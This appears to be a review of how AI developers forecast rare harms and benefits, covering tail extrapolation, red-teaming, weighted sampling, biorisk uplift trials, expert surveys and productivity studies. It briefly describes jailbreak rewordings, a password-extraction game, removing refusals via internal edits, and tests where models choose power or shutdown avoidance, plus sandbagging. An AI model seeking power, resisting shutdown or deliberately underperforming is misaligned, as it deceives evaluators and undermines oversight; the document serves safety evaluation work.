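For the main test, a version of Claude trained without refusals wrote prompts asking for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics, 100,000 for each. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Anthropic models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten.

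| Forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 6–7 times | 2,000–11,000 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 20 times | 300 times |

(The errors are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors. For the second row, the team measured the probability of a key word instead of the whole sentence.)

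When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their worst-query forecasts, 72% were that close. The typical error was a factor of 50, so if it covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses averaged at least a factor of 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so a forecast could be off by a large factor and still have a small absolute error.

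The direction of an error matters as well, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

One sentence is a poor measure of harmful help because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the team therefore sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Another test covered misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid a shutdown. Forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions and may act differently without a list of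 options.

All these forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, because generating billions of replies to check a longer forecast would cost too much. A developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion real ones would have to extend the line to a million times as many prompts as were tested.

### When real prompts differ from test prompts

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool, but a developer cannot guarantee it.

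Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts from WildChat that WildChat's creators had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

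Their analysis suggests why these forecasts were too low, unlike most of the original ones. Random variation among the top scores tends to make a forecast slightly too high. But if real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Prompts that one model wrote to the same instructions probably include fewer of these unexpected kinds than prompts from the public.

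Schwarzer and Niekum also built a game in which a model must keep a password secret from prompts designed to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the larger set contained the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale. They also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

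Attackers make the assumption even less realistic because they adapt. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model that received them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading prejudice raised the probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who finds such a wording can post it online, and thousands of people may copy it. A prompt that was one in 100 million during testing then becomes common, so a forecast based on its earlier rarity no longer holds.

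New uses cause a similar problem, even when users mean no harm. If the health company lets its assistant order medicines, users will send requests that are missing from its old prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest running a small beta test to collect current prompts and updating the forecast during deployment as the highest elicitation probabilities change. These steps would help with gradual changes but would give little warning of an attack that spreads in an afternoon.

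Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Training it so that its highest risk scores fall close to the line cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Without safeguards, this training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. The highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50% when the safeguards were left out, even as the forecasts improved. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

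### Searching for failures

Red-teaming finds rare failures by deliberately searching for prompts that cause them. Suppose a program tries 50,000 wordings and finds one that makes the health assistant recommend a fatal dose. The company now knows that the failure is possible and can try to fix it, but it doesn't know whether a real parent will type something similar every week or never. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basic trade-off. A search reaches extreme failures by changing the mix of prompts, so its results no longer show how likely those failures are in real use.

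Red-teaming that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have tried the wrong kind of attack or stopped too soon. But for deliberate misuse, red-teaming can be more informative than a forecast from ordinary prompts, because attackers also search for failures. If outside testers break a safeguard in two days, the developer should expect determined attackers to break it too, even if ordinary users would rarely do so by accident.

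Forecasts can also make red-teaming cheaper. Jones and colleagues considered a team that can generate attacks with either a cheap model or a better but more expensive one. Their forecasts correctly identified the better use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

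### Weighted sampling

Weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, tests risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Each failure counts in proportion to how common its case is in real use compared with the test:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum over failures of (real frequency ÷ test frequency)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about a child's dose, and the assistant gives a fatal answer to one in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. A random test of 10,000 conversations would include about 10 on children's doses and would almost certainly find no failure. If the company instead tests 10,000 conversations about children's doses, it will find about 10 failures. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure because these conversations are 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use. The estimate is therefore 0.01 failures in 10,000 conversations, or one in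 a million, which is the true rate.

This works only if the company samples every kind of conversation in which failures occur. If the assistant also gives fatal answers about sleeping pills, a test of children's doses will miss them, and the estimate will be too low.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested how many runs the method saves on school maths problems. With plain sampling, measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million runs. But failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by a small OpenAI model occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning where failures clustered, the team's program needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Each problem was a template with about 100,000 versions, all with known answers. The team therefore knew the exact frequencies needed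 for the correction, whereas a developer has no such list for real conversations.

Angell and colleagues weight the replies instead of the prompts. They alter a model's internal calculations to make it less likely to refuse, collect its harmful replies, and correct for how much more likely the altered model was to write each one than the unaltered model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model. It also fixes a weakness of the original forecasts by measuring the probability of any harmful reply instead of one chosen sentence. They used these measurements to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, and the forecasts matched the actual results well. But the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same requests. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers rarely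 have, and depends on another model to judge which replies are harmful.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, address the related problem of predicting results over many attempts from only a few. They found that the usual curve-fitting methods predict poorly when data is scarce. Their own method models how success rates vary between tasks and makes more attempts at the hardest ones.

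Another approach reaches a rare failure in steps. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) in response to near-random text, which wastes computing power. The longest tenth of its first replies exceeded 878 tokens. The program varied the prompts behind those replies, kept only variations that also passed 878, and found that the longest tenth of the new replies exceeded 1,719. After one more step, to 8,118 tokens, about a third of the replies passed 20,000. Multiplying the steps gives the probability:

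0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

The program needed 3,700 replies. Plain sampling would have found about one case in that many. Eshra and colleagues warn that the result does not forecast real use, because people do not type near-random text. With other open models, the estimate varied by up to a factor of 100 depending on how the program generated its prompts.

For still rarer events, the search may fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Weighted searches through possible prompts often found none that triggered the event and gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. Methods that work on the model's internal calculations avoided most of these zeros, but which of them was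 best depended on which kind of mistake would do more harm. One tended to overestimate the probability, which suits a check for catastrophic failures, while another was less biased and would raise fewer false alarms.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, for example if an agent can reach live systems. Extrapolation avoids this danger because it needs only near misses.

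Williams and colleagues suggest adding weighted sampling to deployment simulation so that it could measure rarer failures. Weighting would still not cover requests that only the new model can handle, because past conversations don't include them.

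## How are severe harms estimated before any has happened?

No one is known to have used AI to start an epidemic, so a developer can't estimate the likelihood from past cases. Instead, the developer has to break the harm into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates. Experiments can supply some of these estimates, such as how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. Others, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic, come from expert judgement.

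### A threat model with numbers

Suppose a company plans to release a tool that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. Criminals could use it to phone a firm's accounts department, pretend to be the boss and ask for an urgent payment. The company's safety team estimates each step of this fraud twice, once with the tools criminals already have and once with the new one. (All the figures are invented.)

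| Step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals able to attempt the fraud | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Calls each one makes in a year | 20 | 40 |
| Calls that reach someone who can make payments | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those people who agree to pay | 2% | 5% |
| Payments that banks fail to stop | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Expected loss in a year** | **$800,000** | **$12 million** |

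The last row is the product of the rows above it. The marginal risk is the difference between the columns, $11.2 million a year.

Losses become 15 times as large because the tool triples the number of criminals, doubles the number of calls each one makes and makes each call 2.5 times as likely to persuade someone. The company could measure the change in persuasiveness in an experiment by having actors make fake calls to volunteers. It cannot run an experiment on how many people will take up fraud. If it reported only what it could measure, it would forecast losses 2.5 times as large instead of 15 times.

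Errors multiply along the chain too. Suppose each of the six estimates in the second column could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all six are wrong in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and a typical total error is a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. An error of that size in either direction gives the $12 million forecast a range of about $2 million to $66 million. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent when one team makes all the estimates from the same evidence.

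The ratio between the columns is easier to estimate than either total. If the team is wrong about the average loss, both columns change by the same proportion, and the tool still makes losses 15 times as large. But the company also needs the totals, because a very small risk may still be small after a 15-fold increase.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the same arithmetic for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The chain has six factors: how many people have various levels of education, what share could make a virus, what share of those would not be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

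Righetti considered a future AI system that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. He estimated that, without safeguards, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year, an average over many years with no deaths and a few with millions.

Righetti estimated the uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The 90% range was 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's analysis,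 so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

### Capability thresholds

Large developers usually base their safety policies on capability thresholds instead of probabilities like these. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model's risks intolerable without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological weapons.

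A threshold concerns the part of the chain of events leading to harm that a developer can test. Before release, the developer can check whether a model explains laboratory work well enough for a beginner to follow, but it can't test how many people want to start an epidemic or how many of them the police would catch. A threshold lets the developer commit in advance to adding safeguards without first answering those questions.

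The Forum lists, roughly in order of cost, several ways developers check whether a model has reached a threshold. The cheapest is to compare the model with an earlier one already judged safe. If the voice company finds that its new tool fools listeners less often than one it already sells, it might stop there. Otherwise, it could test whether the tool removes a bottleneck, an obstacle that experts think prevents most attacks. For this fraud, the bottleneck might be keeping up a convincing voice when the listener asks questions. The most expensive method is to simulate much of the attack, with some people using the model and others working without it.

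Anthropic has also written that quiz scores are not enough to assess biological risk, and that evaluations should involve real people and closely match the feared scenario.

This compromise on thresholds has critics on opposite sides. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that developers know when they are approaching one. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* objects that some companies set their thresholds too high. Today's leading models outscore virologists on some tests, so a company could judge a virologist's skills "not concerning enough", even though a virologist could do great harm.

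Righetti's threshold is more definite than most because it specifies an experimental result. A model crosses it if a randomised trial finds that 10% more science graduates can make the virus with the model's help, and an expert panel rates the attack plans it helps produce as satisfactory.

### Trials with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers have some people work with AI and others without it, and compare how well they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

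The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Righetti's threshold requires an increase of about ten percentage points, and this trial found no increase. But its tasks were simpler than a real attack, and nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

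Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on single tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. In a task on growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

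AI had a much larger effect in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

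The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and only the other 47 were assigned at random. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone had received the key research paper. This suggests that the models would have helped there mainly by finding the right information.

Many people attributed the gap between the two trials to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing and watching. The participants' opinions support this, because both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI also found it less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second.

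In a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that bad advice was part of the problem. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked at a task in which people had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which seems to show that most of them failed at the practical work.

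According to the notebooks, many of the 56 requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the practical work could be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody will know how much until someone runs it.

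### Asking experts

When researchers can't run an experiment, they ask experts for probabilities. In structured surveys, they ask every participant the same precise question, then ask how the answer would change if a specified event occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest such study of AI and biological weapons, a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters.

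Experts estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

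Experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models from being downloaded and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Taken literally, the 1.5% forecast should have applied once o3 passed the test. But when the institute then surveyed a different group of forecasters, their median answer to a similar question was only 0.3%. The two groups may have disagreed, the second may have trusted safeguards more, or experts may be poor at predicting how much a test result will change their minds.

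The second group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial before publication. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists with the trial's results.

| Median forecast of the share completing all core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
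|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

Forecasters in these two studies expected models to take years longer than they did to reach expert scores on a written test, but greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A developer that treats a high test score as proof of a large risk would repeat the second mistake.

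After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also said how they would respond if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double their estimate of the risk, presumably because many outbreaks would not involve novices using AI.

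### Modelling cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so forecasters can use real incidents to estimate the risk without AI. Businesses already make such estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a leading method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which uses Monte Carlo simulation to express cyber risk as an expected annual loss in dollars. But attacks can spread between connected systems, and a model that treats an attack as a simple chain of events leaves this out.

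SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has modeled how AI changes these risks. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk of each of a set of attack scenarios without AI. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then estimates how each risk would change if attackers had a model with given scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

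The researchers combine these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on others. In the fraud example, the simple chain assumes that all 3,000 criminals persuade 5% of the people they reach. If the 2,000 newcomers are less skilled and persuade only 2%, the expected loss is $7.2 million instead of $12 million. A network can account for this difference by making the chance of success depend on the criminal's skill.

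Drawing random samples from the network gives the proportional increase in harm and shows which factors contribute most to the increase and to the uncertainty. A developer can use the main sources of uncertainty to decide what to study next. For example, if most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers, another test of the model's hacking ability won't reduce it much.

SaferAI has both people and language models make the estimates, and compares the results. Language models make it practical to estimate many numbers and update them when a new model appears. However, people and language models could agree and both be wrong, because they may rely on the same published reports. Either way, inferring an attacker's success from a test score still requires judgement.

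### What tests and trials can miss

Tests stop being informative when models do too well on them. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor o1. It had used an early version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Developers can replace such tests with harder ones, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, but once models outscore experts on every available test, written tests can no longer show that a model is safe.

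Results from trials with novices may also not apply to real attackers. A determined attacker might already have training, work for years and get advice from other people, while participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. But the participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

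METR (2026) points out that the trial tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they could not do without it. It expects trials of many other threats, such as AI helping a team of experts, to be much harder to design and run. Experts have less to learn from AI, but they also need less help to become dangerous.

A low score may also mean that the testers used the model badly, a problem known as under-elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, experts without AI 33%, and novices with AI 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat the best model, but some participants had found its questions online.

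Better instruction might close some of this gap. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of those with access never showed the models a picture of their work. Using AI more might not have helped, because heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Models might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Forum advises testers to check for sandbagging and refusals before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

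Even a well-run test covers only the tools that exist at the time. Someone may later connect the model to a biology database or build an app that guides beginners through each step. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer mistakes, and warn against using their own results as an estimate of the worst case. Developers can repeat trials as tools improve. According to METR, most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. Forecasters in the second survey expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

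Expert estimates have a different weakness, which is how much they vary. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something or because people tend to move towards the group.

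Estimates of how much AI could multiply the risk vary less. Righetti estimated an increase of about sevenfold, the reviewers sixfold and the Forecasting Research Institute's study fivefold, although they assumed different AI abilities. AI Frontiers argues instead that models already available to the public raise biological risk by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can settle such disagreements by waiting for the outcome. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and about 99.7% if it is 0.03%, so a decade without an outbreak would hardly show which figure was right. Researchers can check forecasts about the steps in the chain, such as the result of a trial, and give more weight to people who predict those well. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards,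 both below the median for the whole group.

### The evidence in system cards

System cards often leave out details that outsiders need to judge these tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a checklist called STREAM to review each chemical or biological test in the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published the cards.

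At least one card fully met 8 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and partly met another 8. None met the other 7. No card included an example question or fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, so readers could not judge the risk of under-elicitation. No card stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong, which makes it easier for a company to explain away a worrying score after seeing it.

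Leaving out a comparison can also change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed steady improvement but not whether the model had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which favoured the model in that comparison.

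Each company did some things better than the others. For example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but omitted the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues did not assess uplift trials or red-teaming, which STREAM does not cover. They also chose three of the most detailed cards available in spring 2025. Some other developers had published no card for their main model, or too little about their chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

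## How are benefits predicted, and how accurate are the predictions?

Developers and researchers predict the benefits of AI by testing models on professional work, running trials with users, or extrapolating from those results to a whole economy. They have checked few of these predictions against what happened. In the best-documented case, experts expected AI tools to make programmers much faster, but the tools slowed them down. Predictions can also be too low. Models have improved at office work much faster than their early results suggested.

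### Tests built from professional work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing which microphones and speakers each musician needs. The average task takes a professional nearly seven hours.

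Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work at least as good as the person's. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

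OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newer model, gives no GDPval score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test on current models. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, but the next few models were too close behind to show which was best. The ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how far ahead of or behind professionals today's models are.

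In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models on GDPval as roughly linear. Scores had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. A straight line through those two points gives about 51% for March 2026, but GPT-5.4, released that month, scored 83.0%. Some of the rise may come from training on this kind of task. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and that its performance improved.

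### From a good draft to time saved

OpenAI also reported that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than professionals. It added that this figure counts only the model's working time, not the time people spend supervising the model, asking for changes and using the results.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional would save after checking the model's work and redoing it whenever it isn't good enough:

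expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time to check its work, H is the time the professional would need alone, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. On average H is 404 minutes and R is 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39%, so the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional. A professional who used GPT-5 would be only 1.12 times as fast as before, and one who used GPT-4o would be slower than with no AI.

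Better models save more time, but the need to check their work limits the gain. If the model's work were good enough in 85% of cases (w = 85%) and the times stayed the same, the professional would be 2.3 times as fast. Even if the work were always good enough, the professional would be at most 3.6 times as fast, because checking it would still take 109 minutes.

The formula underestimates benefits because people can often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also ignores the harm from serious mistakes, which makes it too optimistic. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as wrong diagnoses or insults to customers. GDPval's instructions also specify exactly what to do, while people at work often have to find out what the job is. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average.

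### The 2025 trial of experienced programmers

A trial in which people do their own work includes the checking and correcting that GDPval leaves out. METR ran one with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

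Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

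Some earlier studies counted lines of code or numbers of changes, which AI can increase without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by settling the list of tasks before deciding which ones could be done with AI.

| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
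| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

The economists expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 37 minutes with it. Based on the measured effect, it would take about 71 minutes. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR had offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. They may have relied on earlier experiments, which found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21% or 56%. The tasks in those experiments were artificial. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which is much easier for AI than changing a project with a million lines of code.

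The programmers knew their own work well enough that their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They were wrong only about how much AI would help, and they were still wrong after many hours of using it.

The recordings show that when the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complex, the programmers already knew the projects very well, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the programmers were too optimistic about the AI. Over-optimism presumably contributed because people who expect AI to help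 keep using it when it doesn't.

The estimated slowdown of 19% is uncertain, with a range of 2% to 39%. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. Before METR adjusted for difficulty, the difference in time was 34%. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people who work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Later trials and newer tools

The 2025 result no longer applies to the tools programmers use. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. It reduced the time by 4% for the new programmers, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

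METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would otherwise take 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. METR was redesigning the experiment, and thought programmers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year before.

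In this second trial, the programmers' forecasts seem to have been somewhat informative about where AI would help. The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Models have also improved at meeting projects' standards for code, where they fell short in the first trial. METR had early evidence at the time that AI agents could often write working code but left out tests and documentation that the projects required. GPT-6 Astra now scores 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code.

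Surveys suggest much larger gains than either trial. METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. People can be faster without producing much more value if they use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one.

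These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

In the survey, the median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times by March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, but that would compare the forecast with another opinion instead of a measurement.

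Even when one programmer really does get more done, the rest of the team may lose time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

### Medical advice for the public

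Programmers can at least tell when code doesn't run, but someone with chest pain may have no way of knowing that a chatbot has misunderstood them.

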